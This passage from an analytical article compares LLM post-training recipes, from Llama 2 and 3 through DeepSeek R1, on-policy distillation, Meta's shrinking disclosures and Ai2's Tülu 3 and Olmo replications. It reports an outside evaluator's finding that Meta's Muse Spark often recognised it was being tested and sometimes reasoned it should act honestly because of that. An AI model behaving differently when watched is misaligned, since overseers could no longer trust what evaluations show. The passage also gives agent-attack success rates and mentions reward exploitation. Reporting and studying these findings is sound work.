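Soon after the Llama 3 report, Lambert argued in Interconnects that the three companies had shown what the new default recipe was. It combined model-written answers, human preferences, several rounds of training and heavy filtering. The companies used different algorithms, which fitted his view that the choice of algorithm was secondary.

The documents support most of this, though the companies' methods differed more in some respects than it suggests. Lambert wrote that preferences were now the only human data, but Apple still collected human demonstrations and Nvidia used 10,000 human-annotated SFT examples. Lambert also counted six rounds for Llama 3.1 and four for Nemotron, but these were different kinds of rounds. Each of Meta's brought new human comparisons, while Nvidia's were consecutive training runs, each starting from the model the previous one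 produced, on data mostly ranked by models.

Nvidia's process was more like Meta's, using each new assistant to generate training data for the next. Nvidia used Mixtral to generate the first batch, and the assistant trained on it outperformed Mixtral. Nvidia concluded that a model can outperform the one that generated its training data. But the new assistant also had a stronger base model, which could also explain the improvement.

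If companies got good results with different optimizers, the choice of optimizer probably mattered less than the cycle of generating, judging and filtering data, though Nvidia's scores after each stage make this less certain.

| Test | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | First RPO | Second RPO | Third RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
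| Instruction following (IFEval) | 46.4% | 61.4% | 61.7% | 78.2% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6% | 87.9% | 88.5% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 70.7% | 66.5% | 67.1% | 70.7% | 68.3% | 73.2% |

DPO hardly changed instruction following, while the first run of RPO raised it by 16.5 points. The change in algorithm may explain only part of that gain, because the RPO run also used 300,000 comparisons to DPO's 160,000, filtered them less strictly and started from the DPO model. Apple also reported that MDLOO, its online reinforcement learning method related to GRPO, beat PPO, but its description of the method gave no scores for the comparison.

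The evidence shows that a company could build a competitive assistant with any of several optimizers, but not that a given company would have done just as well with a different one. Lambert's view has better support from controlled experiments on DPO and PPO, in which the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

Some of this agreement reflects shared reading and shared experience, so it counts for less than three independent discoveries would. Nvidia's report came out a month before the Llama 3 report, so Nvidia can't have copied from it, but both Nvidia and Apple cite the Llama 2 report, InstructGPT and DPO. Staff also carry methods between employers. Lambert, for example, had worked on post-training at Hugging Face before he joined the Allen Institute for AI.

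A larger gap is that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose 2022 papers had set the earlier pattern, published no comparable account of their 2024 models. For OpenAI, Lambert relied on what he had heard about working there. It is reasonable to guess that both companies also ran several rounds and filtered heavily, since their staff faced the same problems, but the three reports offer little evidence about which algorithms or how much human data OpenAI and Anthropic used.

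### How did the recipe change in 2025?

The 2024 recipe was among the most advanced published methods for about six months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. R1 improved mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which bases the reward on checking the model's answer. The Allen Institute had named this method two months earlier.

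In June 2026, Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, a former colleague at the Allen Institute, reviewed the change in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without SFT, and used the resulting model to supply examples of reasoning. It then trained R1 in four stages: a short round of SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, SFT on answers chosen by rejection sampling, and more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek still used rejection sampling, but not DPO, and SFT now served mainly to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

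Tasks with checkable answers suit long training runs because the reward is much harder to exploit than a reward model's score. An answer that looks like a good proof still fails if its final number is wrong. But many ordinary requests can't be checked this way.

Meta also changed its approach, less than nine months after defending DPO as easier to scale. Its *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) described a new order for training Llama 4 Maverick, with light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta had found that SFT and DPO could "over-constrain the model", limiting exploration during reinforcement learning and reducing accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model still produces, so if an earlier stage makes those answers too similar, there are fewer alternatives to reinforce.

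Meta used Llama models to tag SFT examples by difficulty, and removed more than half of the data as too easy. For Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters, it removed 95%. During reinforcement learning, it kept filtering the prompts to retain only those of medium or high difficulty, and for Behemoth it also dropped prompts with "zero advantage". In methods such as GRPO, a prompt has zero advantage when every answer to it gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time and generates eight answers, all eight are correct in 66% of cases. If it solves the problem half the time, all eight get the same reward in less than 1% of cases.

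Meta reversed its approach to online training. Its approach to data changed less, because Llama 3's developers had also favoured difficult examples and used models to find them. Engineering probably contributed to the reversal, since Meta rebuilt its reinforcement learning system for Behemoth and reported about ten times the training efficiency of earlier generations. Meta published no results with any stage removed, so its account, a product announcement of a few paragraphs, is good evidence of what it did but weak evidence of how much each change helped.

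### Why did companies start merging specialists?

According to Interconnects, reinforcement learning that mixes mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks in one run eventually improves some abilities at the expense of others. Several developers responded by training a separate specialist model for each subject and then combining the models.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gave the method its usual name, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. It has three stages:

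1. Fine-tune a general model with SFT.
2. Train specialist models, called teachers, mostly by reinforcement learning on one subject each.
3. Have the general model, called the student, write its own answers, and train it to match the relevant teacher's probabilities at every token.

The student's loss at each position is typically

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid h) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid h)}{p_T(v \mid h)}$$

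where $h$ is the prompt and everything the student has written so far, $v$ runs over the possible next tokens, and $p_T$ is the teacher's probability. This is the KL divergence again. If the student gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% and the teacher gives 20% and 80%, the loss is 0.83. If they agree, it is zero.

On-policy distillation provides 1,000 separate targets for a 1,000-token answer, which might earn only a single reward in RLVR. SFT on a teacher's answers also provides a target for every token, but it only covers text that the teacher wrote, so it doesn't show the student how to continue after its own mistakes, as on-policy distillation does.

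Meta and Apple had tried simpler ways of combining models in 2024. Meta averaged the parameters of models from different experiments at each training stage, and used a code expert model to generate training answers for Llama 3. Apple also generated training answers this way, using a committee with a wider range of models. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* presents its method as an alternative to both averaging parameters and training on a fixed set of answers from expert models.

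DeepSeek moved in the same direction in two steps. For its V3.2 model in December 2025, it used answers from six specialists for SFT, then did a single run of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" the mixed run in the next model. DeepSeek still used reinforcement learning earlier in the process, when it trained each specialist with SFT and then GRPO. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) counts more than ten teachers for DeepSeek-V4 and names two other models, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2, that combine specialists in similar ways. The method was still in use in November, when *Micius-Flash* (2026) described merging four teachers.

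Nvidia ran into a practical limit with Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, which it trained using more than ten teachers in two rounds of distillation. Lambert and Timbers report that Nvidia could not simply merge teachers whose training had differed too much from the student's. According to Nvidia, such a student writes text unlike what the teacher was trained on, so the teacher's probabilities become a poor guide. The problem arose because teams were developing the teachers and the student at the same time, which is also one of the method's main attractions for a large company.

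Not every company trained its models the same way. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train one model on the answers of three specialist models, then ran more reinforcement learning. The Chinese model GLM-5 was trained with reinforcement learning on one kind of ability at a time. Timbers said it was unclear how much better on-policy distillation was than SFT on specialists' answers. In Nvidia's results, the student model usually performed somewhat worse than its teachers.

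### Which parts of the 2024 recipe remained?

Developers still reported using SFT, model-written training data, filtering and repeated cycles in 2026, but the purposes of these methods have shifted. Developers now use SFT mostly as a starting point for reinforcement learning, and they often filter to find problems of the right difficulty, as GLM-5's developers did. Some still fine-tune on selected answers from specialist models, a method that closely resembles Llama 3's rejection sampling.

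Developers have largely stopped using DPO. Llama 4 kept a light version in 2025, and the Allen Institute used it for Olmo 3 late that year, but none of the leading recipes that Interconnects reviewed for 2026 include it. Lambert suspected that DPO had been most useful for fixing flaws in models trained on other models' answers, and that developers with a more refined process had less to gain from it. He still thought it was a cheap way for a new team to make progress.

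It is less clear how much companies still rely on human preferences. Reward models are no longer the main target of training in the published recipes, although Lambert expected that companies still used some human preference data. Nvidia ended the training of Nemotron 3 Super, a smaller relative of Ultra, with a conventional RLHF stage, and Timbers described the gains as "pretty massive". He thought that some of the changes since 2024 came more from fashion than from careful experiments. The Nemotron result supports him, and is a good reason not to assume that a method stopped working because reports no longer mention it.

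The group of companies that publish details of their post-training has also changed since 2024. Lambert found Chinese developers much more willing to share fine technical detail. When Apple announced its 2026 models, which it built with Google, it described post-training in a single sentence, saying it had expanded the process, "combining supervised fine-tuning with multi-stage reinforcement learning".

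## What did the reports leave out?

Meta's two reports explain their methods at length, but anyone rebuilding Llama 2-Chat or Llama 3.1 Instruct would also need the materials. The table sorts these by whether Meta released them for download, only described them, or did neither.

| What a replicator needs | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base and assistant weights | Released, except the 34B models | Released at all three sizes |
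| Prompts and example answers | Described, with a few printed | Described, with a few printed |
| Preference data | Described, with a count for each weekly batch | Described, as shares without a total |
| Reward-model weights | Absent, though the training method is described in detail | Absent, with a short description of the training |
| Full annotation guidelines | Described in summary | Described briefly |
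| Data mix in each round | Described for the reward models only | Described overall, absent by round |
| Failed experiments | Some described, mostly without figures | Some described, mostly without figures |
| Staff | Names listed, time spent absent | Names listed, time spent absent |
| Vendors' names and prices | Absent | Absent |

The Llama 2 report has enough detail for a team with its own comparisons to train a similar reward model. Touvron and colleagues made one pass over the data, with 512 pairs in each batch and a maximum learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the 70B model. Public datasets supplied 1.5 million of the 2.9 million comparisons they listed. An outsider can still get most of those, but they are less useful than the rest because about nine in ten contain a single turn and none compares answers from Llama 2-Chat.

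Checking the result against Meta's is harder. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. On the helpfulness comparisons, its reward model was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4. Without the test set or the reward model, nobody outside Meta can test whether a newer judge would do better.

Llama 3's report says much more than Llama 2's about how Meta made its post-training data, but less about how much it collected. Neither report gives the total amount of money or computing that post-training took. Meta did report 3,311,616 hours of processor time for Llama 2's pretraining and estimated the carbon emissions.

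### How do missing figures weaken Meta's claims?

Meta gave no figures to show that adding older samples had fixed Llama 2-Chat's forgetting. Each new version was also trained with more prompts and a better reward model, so some of the lost ability might have come back without the older samples. To isolate their effect, Meta would have had to train the next version both with and without them.

Meta's preference for DPO over PPO in Llama 3 is ambiguous for a similar reason. DPO may have done better when both methods had the same amount of compute, or even when PPO ran for as long as it needed. In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, PPO took about eight times as long as DPO, so a PPO run stopped when DPO finished would be only about an eighth complete. A win at equal compute would be a good reason for Meta to choose DPO and would not conflict with the studies that favoured PPO, whereas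 an outright win would.

Meta acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce Llama 3's safety results, because the test prompts are internal. The choice of prompts can decide which model looks safer. Suppose assistant A breaks the safety policy on 1% of easy attacks and 30% of hard ones, while assistant B breaks it on 4% and 10%. If 90% of the test consists of easy attacks, A's violation rate is 3.9% and B's is 4.6%. If the test is half easy and half hard, A's rate is 15.5% and B's is 7%. The developer's definition of harm can also affect the comparison. Touvron and colleagues warned that their content standards were likely to favour Llama 2-Chat, and the same may be true of Llama 3.

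Because Meta released Llama 3's weights, outsiders could run their own safety tests, as Cui and colleagues did for false refusals. They can't test the claims about forgetting and DPO this way, because Meta released only the final models. Releasing the version of Llama 2-Chat that had forgotten how to rhyme, or the best Llama 3 model trained with PPO, would have made those claims much easier to check.

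### Why might Meta withhold the data?

Meta's reports say little about why they leave things out. The Llama 2 report does explain that Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter model because it had not had time for enough red teaming. OpenAI was more direct in its GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of the model's design and training.

Competition is an obvious reason to keep preference data private, since Meta spent millions of dollars on it and a rival could use it for free. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that releasing Llama would not undercut the company, because its business was not selling access to models. That argument fits less well now that Meta has more to lose from helping competitors. In October 2026 it began offering its most capable models to developers through its own interface, as Meta's *Muse Wonder*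 (2026) announced.

A rival can also get some of the benefit without the data, by using Llama's answers to improve its own language model. Llama 2's licence prohibited this, but Llama 4's allows it. The answers can't replace the human judgements, which are more expensive.

Annotators' privacy is a reasonable concern, because people sometimes mention personal details in conversation. But Anthropic and OpenAssistant published large collections of human comparisons and messages, which suggests that a developer can manage the risk. Privacy also does not explain withholding the annotators' full instructions, or facts about the whole workforce such as average pay.

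Disclosing training data can also expose a company to lawsuits. In February 2023, Meta's paper on the first LLaMA listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the pretraining data. Richard Kadrey and other authors cited that list when they sued Meta for copyright infringement in July. The Llama 2 report came out less than two weeks later and described its pretraining data only as "a new mix of publicly available online data". The lawsuit probably came too late to explain the change, but Meta may already have been worried about the risk.

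Some information about Llama's training data came out in court. In his June 2025 decision in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria recounted how Meta had downloaded books to train Llama from shadow libraries, which distribute copyrighted works without permission. He ruled that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use on the evidence they had presented. The dispute concerned pretraining, and copyright is a weaker reason to withhold comparisons that Meta had commissioned. Copyright may be a stronger reason to withhold Llama 3's synthetic data, since Meta built many of its examples from code and documents that other people had written.

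Safety data could also help someone attack the model. Llama 2's safety comparisons include many examples of attacks that worked. If Meta published its test prompts, developers could train on them, deliberately or not, and later scores would be unreliable. Borderline prompts carry much less risk of misuse. Meta could have published half of them and kept the rest private to check whether later models had just learned the published ones.

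These are fairly good reasons for withholding raw data, but poor ones for leaving out a benchmark score from a PPO run or the total number of comparisons. Those figures would reveal nothing about an annotator and be of little use to an attacker.

### Does Llama count as open source?

Meta has called Llama open source since 2023. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, objected within days of Llama 2's release. Its definition for software requires a licence that doesn't discriminate against particular people or uses. Llama 2's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and its rules prohibited some uses.

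In October 2024, the OSI published a separate definition for AI that also covers training. A developer must release the code and provide enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to release data it can't legally share, but must describe it and say where others can get whatever is available. Neither Llama report meets that standard. Meta disputed the definition, arguing that no single definition could cover such complex systems.

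Few other prominent models would meet the OSI's standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the OSI asks for. The report's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code, so meeting the standard is possible.

The two objections to Meta's use of the term are separate. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026, has the Apache 2.0 licence, which the OSI accepts for software, so the objection to the licence no longer applies. But according to Unsloth's copy of the documentation, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta describes the training data in one sentence, as a mixture of public data, data from third parties and information from Meta's products, which outside vendors and Meta staff had "curated and enriched". Glimmer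 is more open than Llama 2 for people who want to use the model, but much less open for those who want to learn how Meta trained it.

### How did the transparency index score Meta?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, awards AI companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. In October 2023, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that Llama 2 ranked first among ten models, with 54 points. Meta's score rose to 60 in May 2024, then fell to 31 in December 2025, when the latest edition assessed Llama 4. According to Stanford HAI, Meta had gone from first to last among the six companies that appeared in all three editions.

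Part of the fall comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the questions and set a higher standard for several of them, and the average score fell by 17 points. But of the nine companies that were also in the 2024 edition, two improved their scores, four lost fewer than 10 points, and Meta lost 29. Only the French company Mistral lost more. Meta had submitted information to the researchers, so a refusal to take part can't explain its low score.

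The individual scores in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* show what was missing. Meta earned points for Llama 4's downloadable weights, its architecture, the size of its training data and its carbon emissions. It got none for several questions about post-training:

- who supplied new human-written data, and what instructions Meta gave them
- how much annotators earned, where they lived and what protections they had
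- which models produced the synthetic data, and for what purpose
- what the stages of training were, and what each was meant to achieve
- what the model cost to build

At least one of these scores is harsh. The index says Meta provided no information about the stages of training, even though Meta's Llama 4 announcement, which the index cites in answer to another question, outlined the stages of Maverick's post-training. Those few paragraphs may not have met the researchers' requirement for a complete description, but they did provide some information.

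The index never scored the Llama 3 report, which came out two months after the 2024 edition. Under the 2025 rules, that report would probably have earned points for disclosing its training stages and the purposes of its synthetic data, but not for annotators' pay or the model's cost. The drop in Meta's score from 60 to 31 therefore doesn't reflect the company's most detailed account of post-training, and it makes the decline in transparency look steadier than it was.

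### What has Meta published since Llama 3?

Meta has disclosed much less about post-training since Llama 3, though it has published more about some kinds of safety testing. In April 2025, it released Llama 4's weights with an announcement and a model card (a short document about a model's properties and uses), but no technical report. Meta disclosed in the model card that it had trained on public Instagram and Facebook posts and on people's conversations with its assistant. It had said that it did not train Llama 2 on data from its own products.

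A year later, Meta stopped releasing the weights of its main model as well. Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, was proprietary, although Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta did not disclose details including the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods.

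Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives some details of post-training. More than 1,000 physicians helped prepare the health data. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and penalised long reasoning. On some tests, the model's reasoning grew longer, then shorter, then longer again during training. Meta's graphs show accuracy rising on both the training problems and unseen tasks, but they measure training in steps. A step can contain any number of answers, so the graphs don't show how much computing the gains required. The post doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm or give the number of training problems.

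An outside review found a similar gap in Meta's data disclosures for Muse Spark. European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In July 2026, AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), from a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gave Meta's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The section on synthetic data scored 16% for transparency and zero for usefulness. If Muse Spark relied on model-written examples as heavily as Llama 3 did, that section is the most relevant to post-training.

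Meta has, however, begun to disclose more about safety. With Muse Spark, it published a separate *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its announcement of the model also included an awkward finding by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Of all the models Apollo had observed, Muse Spark most often recognised that it was being tested, and it sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because of the test. Meta's follow-up found early signs that this awareness affected the model's behaviour on a small number of tests. For Muse Glimmer, Meta named the competitors in its safety comparisons, which it had not done for Llama 3. In a test of attacks on AI agents, 28.4% succeeded against Glimmer, compared with 25.6% against Google's Gemma4-31B and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

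In October 2026, Meta returned to releasing the weights of a large model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active per token. The licence is Meta's own, with "limited commercial terms", although PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, calls the model a top "open source choice for safety". The team says Meta gave this version extra safety post-training because people who download it can run it without the filters that surround Meta's own service. It doesn't describe that training. Developers can fine-tune the model with public tools for SFT and reinforcement learning, but they have to supply their own data and work out their own recipe.

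## Could outsiders rebuild the Llama 3 recipe?

In November 2024, four months after the Llama 3 report, a team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made the fullest public attempt to match Meta's results. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and aimed to beat Llama 3.1 Instruct. Sharing a base model makes the comparison unusually clean, because differences in pretraining can't explain differences in scores. The team also released the kinds of material Meta had withheld, including prompts, answers, preference pairs, training code and the model after every stage.

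### From prompts to preferences

The team began by collecting prompts from public datasets with clear licences. It left out the ShareGPT conversations used to train Vicuna, because users had shared them without agreeing to their use in training. It had GPT-4o write new prompts for mathematics, coding and precise instructions. A model asked for thousands of mathematics problems tends to repeat itself, so each request described a different persona, such as a machine learning researcher, from a collection of about 250,000.

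Some public datasets contained questions from the tests the team planned to use. The team treated a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens fell within eight-token sequences that also appeared in a training prompt. It removed 11.3% of one mathematics dataset on this basis.

SFT used 939,344 prompts. The team generally kept existing answers when people or leading models had written them, and had GPT-4o write most of the rest. To find out what each kind of data contributed, the team retrained the 8B model without that kind.

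| Data removed | Test most affected | Score with the data | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 76.2 | 64.1 |
| Persona-based prompts | IFEval | 72.8 | 53.6 |
| Real users' conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| Safety | Average of six safety tests | 93.1 | 74.7 |

The persona-based prompts had a large effect on IFEval, but they evidently taught the model the test's 25 types of constraint, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and not how to follow precise instructions in general. The prompts covered those same 25 types. On a test that Lambert and colleagues built with 52 other constraints, the model scored 17.6 with the persona data and 18.0 without it.

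For the DPO stage, the Tülu 3 team sampled answers to each prompt from four models, drawn from a pool of open and commercial models. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The team used the answer with the highest average as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. In some pairs, one answer came from Tülu 3's own SFT model, which made the data partly on-policy. The part of the final mix labelled on-policy has only 19,444 pairs, out of 271,409 for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model. Adding prompts improved results, but making extra pairs from the same prompts did not. A set of 383,000 pairs built from 64,000 prompts did no better than one pair per prompt.

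The team used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log ratio by its length in tokens, $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{d_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{d_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

Suppose training makes every token of two answers 1% more likely. The log ratio of a 400-token answer rises to about 4, and that of a 100-token answer to about 1, so ordinary DPO gives the longer answer four times the reward. Dividing each log ratio by the answer's length gives about 0.01 for both.

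In an early test, length-normalised DPO was the only method that improved on the SFT model's average of 55.7. It reached 57.3, compared with 55.2 for ordinary DPO and 55.5 for PPO. But the team tried six settings of the length-normalised version, which scored from 46.8 to 57.3, and only one of ordinary DPO, so the result is better evidence that careful tuning helps than that the change in the loss does. In a later comparison, PPO scored slightly below DPO on average, though the team had not tuned the reward model that PPO relied on. PPO also took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one.

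### Rewarding only correct answers

In the last stage, Lambert and colleagues introduced RLVR. They kept PPO and its KL penalty but replaced the reward model's score with

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if a program finds the answer correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For a precise instruction, it checks whether the response meets the constraint. The 29,946 prompts were the GSM8K and MATH training sets plus 14,973 instructions with constraints. Earlier researchers had rewarded correct answers in mathematics. Tülu 3 extended the idea to instructions and made it one stage in training a general assistant.

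Adding the reward model's score to the program's reward made the results noisier. Starting from the SFT model instead of the DPO model gave the same training reward but usually worse test scores. Over-optimization still occurred with a checkable reward. When the team weakened the KL penalty, which let the model move further from its starting point, the average score across all tests typically fell.

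| Tülu 3's average score | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

RLVR raised Tülu 3's average scores only a little, and much less than DPO did. RLVR's gains were concentrated in the skills it targeted. The 8B model's GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6. For the 405B model, the team used only MATH problems in RLVR and stopped after 75 steps because it lacked computing power, although the score was still rising. The MATH score went from 59.9 to 67.3, but nearly half of that gain recovered what the model had lost during DPO.

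### How much of the lead is real?

Tülu 3 had a higher average score than Llama 3.1 Instruct at all three sizes, but two tests account for most or all of the lead. The table lists Tülu 3's score first in each pair.

| Tests averaged | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests used during development | 65.1 vs 62.9 | 76.2 vs 74.1 | 80.7 vs 79.0 |
| The same, without safety and AlpacaEval 2 | 66.1 vs 65.6 | 77.7 vs 78.0 | 83.6 vs 83.1 |
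| Seven tests held back until the end | 34.2 vs 37.4 | 47.2 vs 51.3 | – |

As with Zephyr, GPT-4 models both supplied the preference labels and judged AlpacaEval 2, which probably helped Tülu 3. The safety score combines six tests, two of which come from the same projects as some of Tülu 3's safety training data. That overlap can't explain the whole difference, because the 8B model also led by 11.9 points on HarmBench, an unrelated set of harmful requests. It also didn't refuse more harmless prompts on XSTest, where the two models scored nearly the same. The safety lead looks real but somewhat inflated, and it had disappeared at 405B.

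The team never looked at the held-back tests while choosing its data and methods, so they are a better guide to general ability. Llama 3.1 Instruct beat Tülu 3 on six of the seven at both sizes. (Lambert and colleagues give Llama's 8B average as 36.4, but the seven scores they list average 37.4.) The largest gap was in mathematics at 70B, where Tülu 3 scored 49.8 and Llama 62.4. The team suspected that training for MATH had led Tülu 3 to write its answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language. This interfered with its reasoning and with the program that extracted its answers.

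These results may be biased too. A Llama model judged most of one of the seven tests, which could favour Llama, and nobody outside Meta knows whether Meta used any of the tests during development. Even so, Tülu 3 seems to have roughly matched Llama 3.1 Instruct on the skills its developers targeted and been somewhat behind on others.

### The same level by another route

The two recipes had little in common beyond SFT and a form of DPO, so matching Meta's scores does not mean reproducing its method.

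| | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Human annotators | GPT-4o |
| Answers compared | From Meta's latest models | Mostly from other developers' models |
| Rounds | Six | One |
| Rejection sampling | In every round | Tried and dropped |
| After DPO | A new round, or the final model | RLVR |

Ai2 could not have followed Meta more closely on preferences because Meta never released its human comparisons. Rejection sampling needed no secret data, but Lambert and colleagues found that it brought little improvement for the computing it used. Publicly available models often failed to pick the best answer. The method worked much better when the original answer stayed among the candidates, as one would expect if the original came from GPT-4o and the new candidates from a weaker model. Meta, by contrast, could sample from its own 405B model and had trained a reward model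 on far more human judgements. Lambert and colleagues also tried online DPO on mathematics problems, but it brought little or no gain on GSM8K and lowered the MATH score.

So Tülu 3 doesn't show that Meta's six rounds were unnecessary. It used answers and judgements from GPT-4o, and so benefited from OpenAI's own post-training. A company trying to build the first assistant of that quality would have had no such model to use.

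The shortcut was cheap. Based on the team's figures for its final runs, post-training took about 860 GPU-hours for the 8B model and 7,300 for the 70B model, or roughly $1,700 and $15,000 at $2 an hour. RLVR for the 405B model took another 11,800 GPU-hours, or about $24,000. These sums leave out experiments, evaluation and payments to OpenAI, but they are far less than the $10 million or more that Lambert thought Meta had spent on preference data.

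Ai2 still depended on Meta for the base model, which mattered a great deal. When the team trained four base models on the same SFT data, their MATH scores differed widely.

| Base model | MATH score after the same SFT |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 56.4 |

Switching from Llama 3.1 8B to a similar-sized Qwen model from Alibaba added 17.9 points, while DPO and RLVR together added only 12.2 to the Llama model. The dependence on GPT-4o was easier to avoid, at least for judging. In a test on 10,000 prompts, labels from Llama 3.1 405B led to an average score of 57.2, compared with 57.3 for labels from GPT-4o.

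### Replacing Meta's base models

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Ai2 then applied Tülu 3's methods, including RLVR, to its own base models, whose pretraining data was also public. The largest had 32 billion parameters. According to Ai2 (2025), it outperformed GPT-4o mini and cost a third as much to train as comparable models.

Hugging Face took a simpler approach for a smaller model. Its *SmolLM3* (2025) introduced a fully open 3-billion-parameter model that beat Meta's Llama 3.2 model of the same size. *SmolLM3 3B* lists the model's post-training as extra training on 140 billion tokens of reasoning text, then SFT and a variant of DPO, with no reinforcement learning. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking training runs, reported that Qwen3-32B generated synthetic data to fill gaps in the reasoning examples. Hugging Face averaged the final parameters with those of an earlier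 version to protect the model's handling of long documents.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is now the most detailed open recipe, published with every dataset and intermediate model. Its 32-billion-parameter base model came close to Llama 3.1 70B, scoring 61.9 against 62.0 in mathematics, leading by 3.4 points in coding, and trailing by 5.6 points on multiple-choice science questions. By these scores, outsiders no longer needed Meta's weights. The comparison slightly overstates Olmo 3's strength as a base model, because Ai2 had added instructions and worked reasoning to the later part of pretraining.

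Olmo 3 has a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but Ai2 changed how it made the preference pairs for Think. Tülu 3's method needed a varied pool of models, and full reasoning was available from only a few. So the team took the chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model about a fiftieth of the size. It labeled each pair by which model was stronger, without comparing the answers.

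A development version of the 7B Think model averaged 70.3 on a set of tests. More SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, which itself averaged 83.2, lowered that to 64.5. DPO on pairs that included the same answers raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suggested that copying these answers did harm because the model had already learned from better examples, but that it could still learn from the contrast with much worse answers. Here the model learned something from comparisons that it could not learn from demonstrations, although the gap between the paired answers was far wider than in Meta's human data.

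Reinforcement learning also gave better results when it followed DPO. The 7B model averaged 74.1 after all three stages and 71.9 when the team skipped DPO, though each figure comes from a single run. The 32B model shows what longer reinforcement learning can do. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and IFBench tests constraints the developers had not trained on.

| Olmo 3 Think 32B | After SFT | After DPO | First release | After 21 more days of RL |
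|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

RLVR improved the model much more than it had in Tülu 3, but the longer run erased all the gains DPO had made on AlpacaEval 2. Programs also no longer checked every answer. Qwen3 32B scored the answers in ordinary conversation, so this part of the training again relied on a model's scores.

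The dependence on other companies therefore largely continued, in a different form. Qwen and DeepSeek models generated most of the new reasoning examples, and GPT-4.1 generated tests for some of the code. Ettinger and colleagues had to remove examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. Anyone can inspect the resulting dataset, but not the data used to train the models that helped generate it.

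### What a fully open model costs

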